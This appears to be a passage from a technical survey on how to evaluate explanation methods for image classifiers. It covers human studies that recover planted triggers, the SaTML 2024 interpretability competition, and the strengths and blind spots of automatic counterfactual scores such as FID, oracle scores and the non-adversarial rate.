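For each trigger, participants saw ten images from one method and had to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. A separate group of 100 participants saw each method's images, and another 100 saw the images from all nine methods together. In the table, each percentage for a kind of trigger is the average over its four triggers.

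| Method | Learned generator? | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualisation of internal units, waves | No | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Visualisation of the class unit, waves | No | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| TABOR | No | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Visualisation of internal units, CPPN | No | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Adversarial patches | No | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
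| Visualisation of the class unit, CPPN | No | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| SNAFUE | Yes, to guide the search | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Retrained GAN | Yes | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Search among a GAN's outputs | Yes | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| All nine together | Some | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The three methods that use a learned generator have the highest averages, entirely because of their results on natural features. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that aren't ImageNet classes, so the GAN had not been trained on "fork" as a category, but its training photographs of food presumably included forks. For patches, the best single method was a visualisation without a learned generator. With it, 97% of people identified the smiley emoji and 73% a green star, compared with 62% and 37% for the search among the GAN's outputs. A learned generator seems to help much more when the trigger looks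 like something in its training data.

Even then, the results are erratic. Nearly everyone (98%) chose the fork when shown images found by searching the GAN's outputs, but only 1% did when shown images from the retrained GAN. The second figure is far below chance, so the retrained GAN's images must have led nearly everyone to a wrong option. A user who saw only those images would have had no warning that they were misleading.

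Some of the higher scores are misleading too. TABOR's images look essentially like noise, yet 45% of people who saw them correctly chose jellybeans. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise looked more like jellybeans than like the other seven options. People can pick the right answer from a list even when the image doesn't show it, but someone debugging a real network has no list.

### The competition that followed

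In September 2023, the researchers invited others to beat the 49%. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe four entries, which MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's web page, ranks as follows:

1. Jieun Yun's team set a new record with an improved version of the retrained GAN.
2. Hayden Moore's team first searched for a patch, then had one AI model describe it in words and a diffusion model redraw it.
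3. Angus Nicolson's entry produced no images. It listed the words to which the network's answer for a class was most sensitive.
4. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow visualised the class unit with a deliberately weak prior, so as not to add features that look sensible but that the network doesn't use.

Casper and colleagues judged the images from Moore's team the most realistic, but they didn't win.

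Tagade and Rumbelow reported that when they maximised the score for a class, features from the network's ordinary training tended to appear in place of the planted trigger. They changed the objective to reduce this, but the tendency remained. A feature can therefore be missing from a visualisation even when no generator is used, because other features raise the score more.

The network also contained four secret triggers, which entrants could search for using any method. Each entrant had one guess per trigger and no list of options.

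| Class | Secret trigger | Yun's team | Nicolson | Moore's team | Tagade and Rumbelow | Nguyen, using SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | Wooden spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon |
| Drum | Carrot | Carrot | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Barrel |
| Coho salmon | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | White dog |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | Flowerpot | Potted plant | Potted plant | Christmas tree | Boxing gloves |

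These results are more convincing than the multiple-choice scores, since nobody would connect drums with carrots by luck. But both entries that found all four triggers had the advantage of comparing the altered network with an ordinary ImageNet network. Someone who wants to know what a network has learned by itself usually has no comparable network that lacks the feature in question.

The wrong guesses may still be true of the network. Boxing gloves often appear next to punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum, so the network may well have learned to respond to both in its ordinary training. If so, these guesses were counted as wrong only because they weren't the planted answer. By the same standard, a picture of the "lawn mower" unit that showed grass but no spoon would fail, even if the unit does respond to grass. For each of these classes, the researchers know for certain only one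 thing that the network uses.

### Easier or stranger than learned features

Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn planted associations unusually strongly, so finding them may be much easier than finding real faults. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* therefore calls the test only "a basic sanity check".

The strength of a trigger can't fully explain these results, though. The styles were among the most effective triggers, yet hardly any method helped people identify them. The natural features were the least effective, and the methods with a generator usually revealed them. The kind of image a method can produce seems to matter more. Most of these methods produce a small patch or a recognisable object, and neither is a good way to show a texture that covers the whole photograph. Casper and colleagues also consider it possible that people can't recognise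 such styles.

A more serious concern is that the researchers chose triggers that the public would easily recognise. The announcement predicts that strong priors will do well for this reason, but the same priors could hide features that nobody has a name for. The scores of 71% to 80% for natural features therefore probably overstate how much generators reveal about features that a network learned by itself.

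Planted associations also avoid the problem of the lawn mower and the grass, because forks and cicadas don't normally appear in the same photograph. If a generator adds a fork to raise the score for "cicada", the association must have come from the classifier. The test is therefore good at exposing missing features but reveals little about added changes. Two4Two does expose added changes, because researchers can vary its correlated attributes separately, but its images are far simpler than photographs.

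Researchers also disagree about what a failure means. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method which does badly on Two4Two would probably do badly on photographs in which features overlap in the same way. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether failing their test is strong evidence against a method. Both positions are reasonable, because what a failure means depends on its cause. Highlighted regions failed on Two4Two partly because an animal's colour and shape occupy the same place, as a face's do in a photograph. But a generator that can't reproduce the style of wood grain might still reveal that a network relies on forks.

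## Automatic scores for generated inputs

Casper and colleagues had to plant triggers in a network and recruit hundreds of participants before they could judge any explanation right or wrong. A developer comparing twenty versions of a method can't do that for each one. Papers on counterfactuals therefore often use scores that a program calculates from the generated inputs. Each score measures something useful, but a method can do well on most of them without showing what the classifier uses.

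In the formulas below, x is an original input, x′ is its edited version, f(x) is the class that the classifier assigns to x, and N is the number of originals.

### Flip rate and distance to the original

The flip rate is the share of edited inputs that reach the intended class:

flip rate = (number of x′ for which f(x′) is the intended class) / N

An edit that leaves the decision unchanged isn't a counterfactual, so a method with a low flip rate has clearly failed. A high flip rate guarantees little, because adversarial examples also change the decision. A method could reach 100% by ignoring the original and always returning the same typical picture of the intended class. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) describes the score as above, but its formula counts every edit that changes the decision, whichever class it reaches. The description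 and the formula differ only when there are more than two classes.

A distance score is meant to check that the edit leaves everything else alone. The simplest ones compare the two images number by number:

L1 = Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|  and  L2 = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

Both favour adversarial examples. Suppose one edit moves each of CaffeNet's 154,587 input numbers by 0.0065, which nobody would notice, and another recolours a patch of 60 by 60 pixels by moving its 10,800 numbers by 0.5. The invisible edit has an L2 of about 2.6 and the visible one an L2 of about 52, so the invisible edit scores about 20 times better. Hvilshøj and colleagues compared two attempts to turn a handwritten 7 into a 9, and the one that still looked like a 7 had a distance about ten times smaller than the one that looked like a 9.

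LPIPS measures the distance between two images by comparing the activations they produce in a trained network, and it agrees better with human perception. Still, neither a smaller nor a larger distance is always better. As *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) points out in a comparison of explanations for deepfake detectors, a distance of zero means the method made no edit, while a very large one means it destroyed the image. Any method can also accept a larger distance for a stronger effect on the classifier, or the reverse, by changing how strongly it edits. *Counter-DECEIVR* therefore varies the strength of each method and compares the resulting curves instead of single numbers.

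### Number of attributes changed

For faces, researchers can count changes that mean something to people. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has 40 yes-or-no labels per photograph, such as "smiling" and "blond hair". A network trained on these labels predicts them before and after the edit, and the score is the average number that change:

attributes changed = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ 1[aₖ(x) ≠ aₖ(x′)]

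Here aₖ(x) is the network's prediction for attribute k, and the bracket equals 1 if the prediction changes and 0 otherwise. A low number suggests that the edit isolates one feature. But an adversarial example may also score low because it changes no attribute, and the score misses changes to anything without a label. The network can also be wrong about what changed. For example, if it detects lipstick partly from heavy eye make-up, an edit to the eyes may count as two changes.

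In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) use a version that takes the size of each change into account. They find the attribute that changed most, divide the average change in the other attributes by that largest change, and subtract the result from 1. In the fruit illustration, an edit that makes a fruit redder by 1 and rounder by 0.8 scores 1 − 0.8/1 = 0.2, while one that changes only the redness scores 1. This ranking is right for the classifier that uses only redness. But if a classifier used redness and roundness equally, an edit that changed both by 1 would show its criteria correctly yet score 0.

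### Fréchet Inception Distance

The usual measure of realism comes from research on image generators. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) runs two sets of images through Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, and compares the activations in one of its late layers. If the activations have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. For counterfactuals, the two sets are often the originals and their edited versions, so a method that returned every original unchanged would get a perfect score of 0.

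FID also does not account for which edited image belongs to which original. Hvilshøj and colleagues note that a good generator could therefore score well with realistic images unrelated to the inputs. FID can also miss adversarial changes, perhaps because they hardly affect the averages. To address this, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) adds versions of FID and LPIPS that use a network trained to resist such changes.

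### Comparing responses instead of images

Mishra and colleagues adapted the Fréchet distance to choose among their 27 settings for visualising the singing detector. They would have preferred to ask people which sounds were useful, but considered this far too slow. Their score compares how strongly the unit responds to 50 generated sounds with how strongly it responds to the 50 real excerpts that excite it most. Each response is a single number, so the formula becomes

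D = (μᵣ − μ_g)² + vᵣ + v_g − 2√(vᵣv_g)

where μᵣ and vᵣ are the mean and variance of the responses to the real excerpts, and μ_g and v_g are those for the generated sounds. The following numbers are only illustrative:

| Sounds | Mean response | Variance | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real excerpts | 10 | 4 | |
| Generated with too little restraint | 78 | 9 | (10 − 78)² + 4 + 9 − 2√36 = 4,625 |
| Generated with too strong a prior | 3 | 1 | (10 − 3)² + 4 + 1 − 2√4 = 50 |

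D is therefore high both when the search is too loosely constrained to produce realistic sounds and when the prior is so strong that the unit barely responds. The variance terms penalise sets of nearly identical sounds, but here they add only 1 to each total.

In the experiment, the best setting scored 1.65, the median 35.9 and the worst 1,557.7. The best and worst settings had the same weight λ on the prior, but the worst took ten times as many steps, each ten times as large. Mishra and colleagues looked at spectrograms from these three settings and found that the order matched their own judgement. They also listened to some of the sounds but left larger listening tests to later work, in which they hoped to have people predict the classifier's response to new sounds.

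Looking at three settings is a weak test of the score. D depends only on how strongly the unit responds, so static that produced the same responses as the real excerpts would get a perfect 0. When Borowski and colleagues stopped their search once the images reached the activation of real photographs, the images showed hardly anything meaningful. The GAN presumably kept Mishra and colleagues' sounds from becoming static, so the score may have worked partly because of the generator. The score also can't detect added features that don't change the unit's response.

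### Oracle score and Label Variation Score

An adversarial change often works on only one network, so a second classifier offers a way to detect it. Hvilshøj and colleagues call this second classifier an oracle, written o, and measure how often the two agree on the edited images:

oracle score = (number of x′ for which f(x′) = o(x′)) / N

In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) object that two classifiers can also agree on a wrong class, so they instead count how often the oracle assigns the edited image to the intended class. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares seven automatic scores with people's judgements. It multiplies the two classifiers' probabilities for the intended class, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give a score of 0.54.

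The oracle score depends on the oracle as well as the edit. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same edited digits with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and then from 0 to 1, retraining the networks for each range. One method's score fell from 73% to 48%. The best method still ranked first, but a comparison between two papers with different settings could easily be wrong.

The Label Variation Score uses a separate oracle for each label and measures how much its probabilities change:

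LVS for label l = (1/N) Σₓ JS(oₗ(x), oₗ(x′))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they change more. If an edit adds make-up to a face, the score for "make-up" should be high and the score for "smiling" low. Hvilshøj and colleagues would also accept a change in "lipstick", because lipstick is a kind of make-up.

This score can reveal an added change only if someone has labelled the feature, but a high value for "lipstick" doesn't show why the lips changed. The classifier may use lipstick, or the generator may have added it because lipstick and other make-up go together in its training data. A user who accepts the change as natural would not distinguish between these two causes.

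### Diversity

A classifier may use several features, and one counterfactual might show only one of them. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues therefore generate two counterfactuals for each original and compare the directions of the changes:

diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

Δ₁ and Δ₂ list how much each of the two edits changes each attribute, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 0 if both edits change the same attributes in the same proportions, and 1 if they change entirely different ones.

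If a classifier uses only redness, a faithful method scores 0 for diversity, because both edits must make the fruit redder. A method that also made the fruit rounder by 0.8 in the first edit and less round by 0.8 in the second would score 0.78, with all of the extra diversity coming from changes to roundness, which the classifier ignores.

### Which scores adversarial changes fool

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested the scores on three methods that produce very different edits. The first follows the classifier's gradient and makes tiny changes that resemble adversarial examples. The second also uses an autoencoder, but its edits mostly look no better than the first's. The third runs an invertible network backwards, as Sixt and colleagues did, and makes larger, more realistic changes. The distance in the table is L1 plus L2, and lower is better for both distance and FID.

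| Images | Method | Distance | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Gradient search | 16 | 50 | 73% |
| Digits | Search with an autoencoder | 43 | 308 | 38% |
| Digits | Invertible network | 99 | 91 | 93% |
| Faces | Gradient search | 147 | 206 | 83% |
| Faces | Search with an autoencoder | 344 | 484 | 33% |
| Faces | Invertible network | 684 | 98 | 90% |

The distance ranked the adversarial-like edits best on both digits and faces. FID ranked them best only on digits, so a researcher couldn't have known in advance whether to trust it. (Hvilshøj and colleagues write that FID favoured both unrealistic methods on digits, but their figures show this only for the gradient search.) IM1 and IM2, two scores based on how well autoencoders reconstruct the edited image, hardly distinguished the three methods on faces. IM2 also gave an almost black image a better score than a readable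 8, presumably because a black image is easy to reconstruct.

The oracle score ranks the realistic method first for both kinds of image, which Hvilshøj and colleagues count as a success. But the gradient search reaches 83% on faces, only seven points behind, even though its edits resembled adversarial examples. The oracle has the same design as the network that the gradient search explained, with different random starting values, and this shared design may help such edits work on both. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also uneven, because the invertible network explains itself rather than the classifier that the other methods explain.

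The Label Variation Score did better on a set of digit images with random labels. A few coloured pixels in the top left corner showed the label, and the digit was irrelevant. The score correctly showed that the two search methods had altered the digits and that the invertible network had changed only the corner. But the researchers had separate labels for the relevant and the irrelevant feature, which someone explaining an ordinary classifier may not have.

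Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting several scores together, such as FID to measure realism and the Label Variation Score to check that the change also affects other classifiers' outputs.

### A committee of classifiers on ImageNet

Väth and colleagues applied such a combination on a much larger scale, using diffusion methods to generate 92,400 edited ImageNet photographs for six trained classifiers and one untrained network. Five of the trained classifiers also served as a committee of oracles for one another's images. The table covers edits between similar classes, such as cheetah to leopard.

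| Classifier explained | Flip rate | Assigned to the intended class by each oracle | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 84% | 66–76% | 1.87 |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 1.16 |
| UNet | 99% | 36–57% | 0.93 |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 0.80 |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 0.94 |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 3.16 |
| Untrained network | 0% | 14–23% | 1.18 |

Nearly every edit changed AlexNet's decision, but no oracle assigned more than 43% of the images to the intended class. Väth and colleagues conclude that most of the edits for the ordinary classifiers were adversarial examples. The exception was the robust ResNet50, which was trained to resist such examples.

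FID and the oracles give conflicting results for the robust network. By FID, the edits for that network are less realistic than those for the untrained one, which has learned nothing and so can't explain anything. Väth and colleagues interpret a low FID as closeness to real images of the new class, but they define it as a comparison between the edited images and the originals, which belong to the old class. A low value may therefore only mean that little changed. They also calculated FID from groups of 50 images, too few to reliably estimate a covariance matrix for 64 features.

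The results for the untrained network also show a problem with the oracles. The oracles assigned roughly a fifth of its images to the intended class, although its gradients carried no information about any class. The method was also using gradients from the robust network to guide its edits, and without them the share fell to between 0% and 4%. An oracle can therefore assign an image to the intended class because of information from a helper network rather than from the classifier being explained. Väth and colleagues suggest discarding every image that the explained classifier doesn't assign to the new class, which would have removed all of these.

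The choice of classes also affects the flip rate. When Väth and colleagues asked for changes between less similar classes, including from animals to food, the flip rate for Swin fell from 90% to 55%.

### The non-adversarial rate

An ordinary oracle may disagree with the classifier simply because it has learned different criteria. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues try to avoid this by training a surrogate, a new network with different random starting values that learns to imitate the classifier. They then count how many successful edits also work on the surrogate:

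non-adversarial rate = (edits that flip both networks) / (edits that flip the original classifier)

An edit that exploits an accident of the original network's weights should fail this test. The rate is part of a wider evaluation based on criteria that Swartout and Moore proposed in 1993 for explanations of expert systems. The evaluation also covers the number of attributes changed and the diversity of the edits, and it puts less emphasis on realism than usual. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue that showing the right features matters more than whether a counterfactual looks good.

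The SCE paper compared its method with three existing diffusion methods, ACE, DiME and FastDiME. Two of the tests used CelebA photographs with a small copyright tag added so that it correlated with smiling. In another, a classifier could use the background to judge the brightness of a square. In the last, all malignant tissue samples came from one hospital and all benign ones from another. Each table cell gives the flip rate, then the non-adversarial rate.

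| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99%, 98% | 100%, 91% | 100%, 78% | 81%, 93% |
| Blond hair | 51%, 80% | 92%, 64% | 75%, 52% | 91%, 98% |
| Smiling with tag, ResNet-18 | 34%, 56% | 89%, 12% | 58%, 15% | 94%, 100% |
| Smiling with tag, vision transformer | 59%, 55% | 90%, 16% | 75%, 11% | 67%, 64% |
| Squares | 3%, 100% | 32%, 28% | 24%, 37% | 100%, 96% |
| Tissue samples | 57%, 29% | 93%, 45% | 78%, 60% | 53%, 100% |

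The rate greatly affects how good a method looks. DiME changed the decision for 89% of the photographs with the tag, but only 12% of those edits also worked on the surrogate, or about 11% of all the photographs. The rate can also mislead if the flip rate is missing. ACE scored 100% on the squares, but it flipped only 3% of the images.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues report that SCE had the best rate in five of the six tests, which is true only if one leaves out ACE's result on the squares. SCE also had an advantage because the test resembles the problem it was designed to solve. SCE searches for edits using a smoothed imitation of the classifier, and the test checks the edits on another imitation.

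Some independent evidence suggests that the non-adversarial rate measures something useful. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues used the counterfactuals to repair classifiers that relied on a misleading feature. A program with access to the correct labels picked out counterfactuals that had changed only that feature, and the researchers then trained the classifier on them with the original label. The "gain" is the share of the classifier's errors that disappeared, so an improvement from 60% to 80% accuracy is a gain of 50%. For the ResNet-18 with the copyright tag, the gains were 70% with SCE, 38% with ACE, 8% with FastDiME and 3% with DiME, which ranks the methods in the same order as their non-adversarial rates.

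### The evaluation in 2026

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026), a later paper from the same group, applies this evaluation to natural and medical images. Its method uses large pretrained generators instead of training a new one for each set of images, and its reported results match or beat those of existing methods.

The most interesting criticism comes from Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, which shares two authors with the 2025 paper. Their new method, DiDAE, edits an image's representation in a large general-purpose vision network, one feature at a time, and a diffusion model turns the result back into an image. On a classifier for blond hair whose training data linked hair colour with gender, they obtained these results:

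| Method | Originals with an edit that flips both networks | Non-adversarial rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE, which moves every image in one fixed direction | 54% | 95% | 5% |
| SCE | 97% | 97% | 23% |
| DiDAE | 59% | 83% | 36% |

SCE has the best non-adversarial rate but not the best gain. Bender, Kunz and colleagues looked at the edits to 16 randomly chosen photographs and found that SCE often changed the decision by painting masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face. These edits also changed the surrogate's decision. The non-adversarial rate excludes edits that fool only one network, but an edit can be meaningless to a person and still fool every network trained on the same data. If it also fools the oracle that measures the attributes, the scores for diversity and for the number of attributes changed may be good as well.

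Bender, Kunz and colleagues therefore look at the gain first, then at randomly chosen images, and then at the other scores. They leave out FID and pixel distance because FID measures a whole set of images rather than a single explanation, and pixel distance gives better scores to many small changes than to one clear change.

This order of priority favors DiDAE, which had the highest gain for blond hair and for tissue samples. But SCE had a higher reported gain on the squares, 91% to DiDAE's 77%. The SCE results on hair and tissue come from a single run each, because each run takes days of computing time.

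Measuring the gain requires a known misleading feature and a person or program to judge the edits. When the researchers labelled whole groups of similar edits for the blond-hair classifier instead of judging each one separately, the gain fell from 33% to 21%. A high gain also shows that the images are good training data, but it does not necessarily show that a person would learn from them what the classifier uses. Bender, Kunz and colleagues call for a blinded study with people to test this.

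### A faithful edit that scores badly

The supermarket's classifier illustrates what may go wrong even if a researcher reports all the usual scores. It labels anything red an apple, and the task is to explain why it labelled a green pear a pear. Suppose the oracle has learned from the same photographs but judges mainly by shape. Three possible edits would then fare roughly as follows:

| Score | Red pear | Round red apple | Green pear with invisible noise |
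|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision flip? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distance to the original | Medium | Large | Tiny |
| Visible attributes changed | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Realism | Poor | Good | Good |
| Does the oracle see an apple? | No | Yes | Probably not |

Only the red pear shows the classifier's criterion without adding anything else, but no single score ranks it first. Realism depends on what the generator has learned about how fruit usually looks, not on the classifier. The oracle rejects the red pear because the oracle doesn't use the classifier's odd rule. An oracle that did use the rule would accept both the red pear and the round apple, so its answer couldn't show that the roundness was unnecessary.

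A surrogate may not solve this problem, even though it learns to imitate the classifier, odd rule included. If nearly all the red fruit it learns from is round, it can imitate the classifier almost perfectly by using shape, and it will then reject the red pear too. Tests that isolate the generator's contribution have to detect the difference in another way.

Väth and colleagues warn against blaming the method for low agreement among the oracles in their results, because the classifier may really rely on features that don't define the class. The low score would then reflect the classifier's behaviour rather than a fault in the method. But the score would also be low if the method had only produced adversarial noise, so someone has to look at the images to find out which it is.

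Defenders of automatic scores can make a strong case in reply that they needed the scores only to rule out clear failures with little effort, not to prove faithfulness. Väth and colleagues generated all their images in about two days on one computer with four graphics processors, and scoring every image prevented them from showing only the attractive ones. Automatic scores were also enough to reveal, without a study with participants, that ACE had failed on 97% of the squares and that most of DiME's edits to the photographs with the tag worked on only one network.

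Bender, Kunz and colleagues make a similar claim when they call their scores necessary but not sufficient. This is true by definition for the flip rate but too strong for oracles, since a red pear can fail an oracle's test and still be the right explanation. A poor oracle score is therefore a good reason to inspect the images before rejecting the method, especially when the classifier may have learned something strange.

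## Experiments that separate the classifier from the generator

The round red apple did well on the usual scores because none of them depends on where the roundness came from. A researcher can find the source by changing one part of the procedure that generates the explanation and keeping the rest the same.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Result that counts against the explanation |
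|---|---|---|
| The image, from a photograph of a class to a visualisation of it | The classifier | The two images activate different units |
| The attribute that the generator has to edit, or whether it has to edit anything | The generator | The generator changes other things too |
| The classifier | The original image and the generator | The edit stays the same |
| The generator | The original image and the classifier | The edit changes |
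| One of the differences between the original and the edit | All the other differences | The classifier doesn't respond |

### Comparing visualisations with photographs layer by layer

In the first of these experiments, Geirhos and colleagues tampered with a network. They wired a unit that responds to feathers and a unit that responds to doughnuts into a circuit with four more units. One of the four is a small classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or a picture from an activation search. The circuit's output follows the feather unit for photographs and the doughnut unit for generated pictures. Its visualisation is therefore a doughnut, even though it does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. When the researchers scrambled the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

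Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain such a circuit, but they might still process photographs and visualisations through largely different units. To check, Geirhos and colleagues used an unaltered Inception V1 and visualised some of its class units. They ran the visualisations and real photographs through the network and calculated the rank correlation r between the activations that two images produce in a layer. They then put the result on a scale with two reference points:

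similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis compares visualisations of a class with photographs of it, r_same compares photographs of the same class, and r_diff compares photographs of different classes. A similarity of 1 means that a cat visualisation is as close to cat photographs as cat photographs are to one another, and 0 means that it is no closer to them than a photograph from another class, such as pizza.

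The similarity was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The sample was small, at ten random classes with ten visualisations each, because comparing everything for all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They repeated their check with two other collections of photographs, one with no ImageNet classes, in case the result only reflected how unusual the visualisations are as images. Photographs of the same class from these collections still produced more similar activations than visualisations and photographs did, except in the last few layers. But both photographs in each pair came from the same collection, whereas the original check compares a generated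 picture with a photograph. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer control. If the drawings also scored near 0, the check would mainly be measuring style.

The check also counts every unit in a layer equally, including those that don't affect the class. A plain red square correctly shows the supermarket classifier's criterion, but it would probably share few activations with photographs of apples, which also contain stalks, shadows and shelves. A method that ignored the classifier and returned a random photograph of the class would score 1 on average. Geirhos and colleagues call the check necessary but not sufficient, but even "necessary" seems too strong unless a visualisation has to resemble whole photographs and not just the features that matter.

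They accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures. Their stronger argument is about the later layers, where units respond to parts of objects. A visualisation of a cat is suspicious if it doesn't activate the units that cats' paws and ears usually activate. Weighting each unit by its contribution to the class, as VITAL does when it generates images, would make the check more convincing. VITAL's images would probably pass the unweighted version, since its search matches their activations to those of photographs.

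The visualisations in this experiment came from a search without a learned generator. Pictures from a generator trained on photographs would probably score higher, but the score couldn't show whether the classifier or the generator was responsible. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

### Testing the generator alone

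A generator can be tested without any classifier to explain, by asking it for an edit whose correct result is known. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, did this for handwritten digits, faces and brain scans. They compared GANs with ordinary variational autoencoders and with hierarchical ones, which use codes at several levels of detail. Each generator works with a graph that specifies which attributes affect which others, and makes an edit in three steps:

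1. Infer from the image everything about it that the listed attributes do not determine.
2. Set one attribute to a new value.
3. Recalculate the attributes that depend on it, and generate the new image.

The test for composition leaves out the second step, so the generator should return the original image. The researchers also ran the image through the generator ten times, feeding each output back in. The table shows the LPIPS distance from the original after one pass and after ten, where lower is better.

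| Images | Ordinary autoencoder | GAN | Hierarchical autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.026, 0.075 | 0.049, 0.184 | 0.006, 0.024 |
| Faces | 0.295, 0.424 | 0.290, 0.462 | 0.063, 0.200 |
| Brain scans | 0.306, 0.384 | 0.268, 0.323 | 0.101, 0.156 |

The ordinary autoencoder blurred the images. The GAN kept them sharp but altered people's features and the background, and in the brain scans it distorted the grey and white matter. The GAN's errors are more dangerous because a viewer can't tell from a sharp image that they are there. If a doctor subtracted a generated healthy scan from a patient's real one, these distortions would appear as disease in the result.

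A partial remedy is to compare the edited image with the generator's own reconstruction of the original, so that errors appearing in both cancel out. It also makes sense to run the classifier on the reconstruction. If its decision differs from its decision on the original, reconstruction alone has altered something that affects the classifier.

Effectiveness measures whether the requested attribute changes, according to a predictor trained on real images. When the task was to turn one digit into another, the hierarchical autoencoder succeeded 97% of the time, the ordinary one 78% and the GAN 45%. In a brain scan example, the task was to shrink the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities. The hierarchical autoencoder shrank them, the ordinary one left them unchanged and the GAN enlarged them.

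A generator that can't change a feature can't be used to show that a classifier relies on it. Researchers can use a test of effectiveness to find such features in advance, but the result also depends on the predictor. After edits to beards, even the hierarchical autoencoder reached an F1 score of only 0.44, where 1 would mean that the predictor always found the intended result. We can't tell from the score alone whether the generator failed to change the beard or the predictor failed to recognise the change.

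A third property, reversibility, requires that changing an attribute and then changing it back restores the original image. Melistas and colleagues left it out because some edits cannot be undone. For example, once a generator has removed someone's glasses, the new image may contain no trace of what the frames looked like.

Realism was again a poor substitute for these tests. On faces with four linked attributes, the GAN had the best FID (28, compared with 36 for the hierarchical autoencoder) but did not preserve the person's identity or the background.

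Even a generator that passes every test may add changes that the classifier ignores, and sometimes it has to. In the set of digits, the thickness of the strokes affects their brightness, so an edit that correctly shows how a digit would have looked with thicker strokes also changes the brightness. If a classifier uses only thickness, it ignores that second change. Melistas and colleagues note that explaining a classifier is a different task from theirs, and for that task a generator that can break the usual links between attributes may be better.

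The results may also not carry over to current explanations. The faces were only 64 by 64 pixels, and the hierarchical autoencoder failed at 256 by 256. On faces, the autoencoder ignored the requested attributes until the researchers trained it further using classifiers. The main comparison did not include diffusion models, which many recent counterfactual methods use.

### Changing the classifier or the generator

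To measure the classifier's influence on an edit, a researcher can keep the generator and replace the classifier with one that has random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so anything recognisable in its edits must have come from somewhere else. Väth and colleagues' experiment included such a network, and its edits revealed the helper network's contribution, which nobody could have discovered by looking at the pictures for the trained classifiers.

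Comparing two trained classifiers is a weaker test. If their edits differ, as the DiG-IN edits sometimes did, the classifiers must have had some influence, but the edits may still be unfaithful. In the fruit illustration, the edit for a classifier that uses only colour makes the fruit redder by 1 and rounder by 0.8, while the edit for one that uses only shape makes it rounder by 1 and redder by 0.8. The edits differ, but each includes a large change to a feature that its classifier does not use.

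Randomising the classifier also takes a lot of computation for methods such as StylEx that train a generator for each classifier, because the generator needs retraining too. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) mention the same obstacle for a fast version of their method, which learns to imitate a single classifier's explanations.

Swapping the generator is a more direct way to look for changes it has added. A generator trained on fruit whose colour and shape vary independently would make the pear redder without making it rounder, which would show that the first generator had added the roundness. Getting the same edit from both generators would be less informative, because they might have learned the same correlation from similar photographs.

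Menadjiev and colleagues swapped the generator in their method for explaining classifiers of time series, such as heartbeat recordings. The method estimates how much each part of a recording contributes to the classifier's output by removing that part. A recording with a gap would look nothing like the data, so a generator fills the gap with a plausible alternative. The default generator is a Gaussian process, a statistical model of random curves, but a variational autoencoder or a diffusion model can replace it.

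They measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between the importance the explanation gives each part and the classifier's response when that part is removed. This also requires removing parts, which they did either by filling the gap with a generated alternative or by splicing in a neutral replacement. They compared the generators on 40 artificial test cases with planted patterns, so they could also check how well the explanations located those patterns.

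| Generator used for the explanation | Faithfulness, generated replacement | Faithfulness, spliced replacement | Agreement with the planted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.662 | −0.092 | 0.585 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.610 | 0.335 | 0.500 |
| Diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 | 0.533 |

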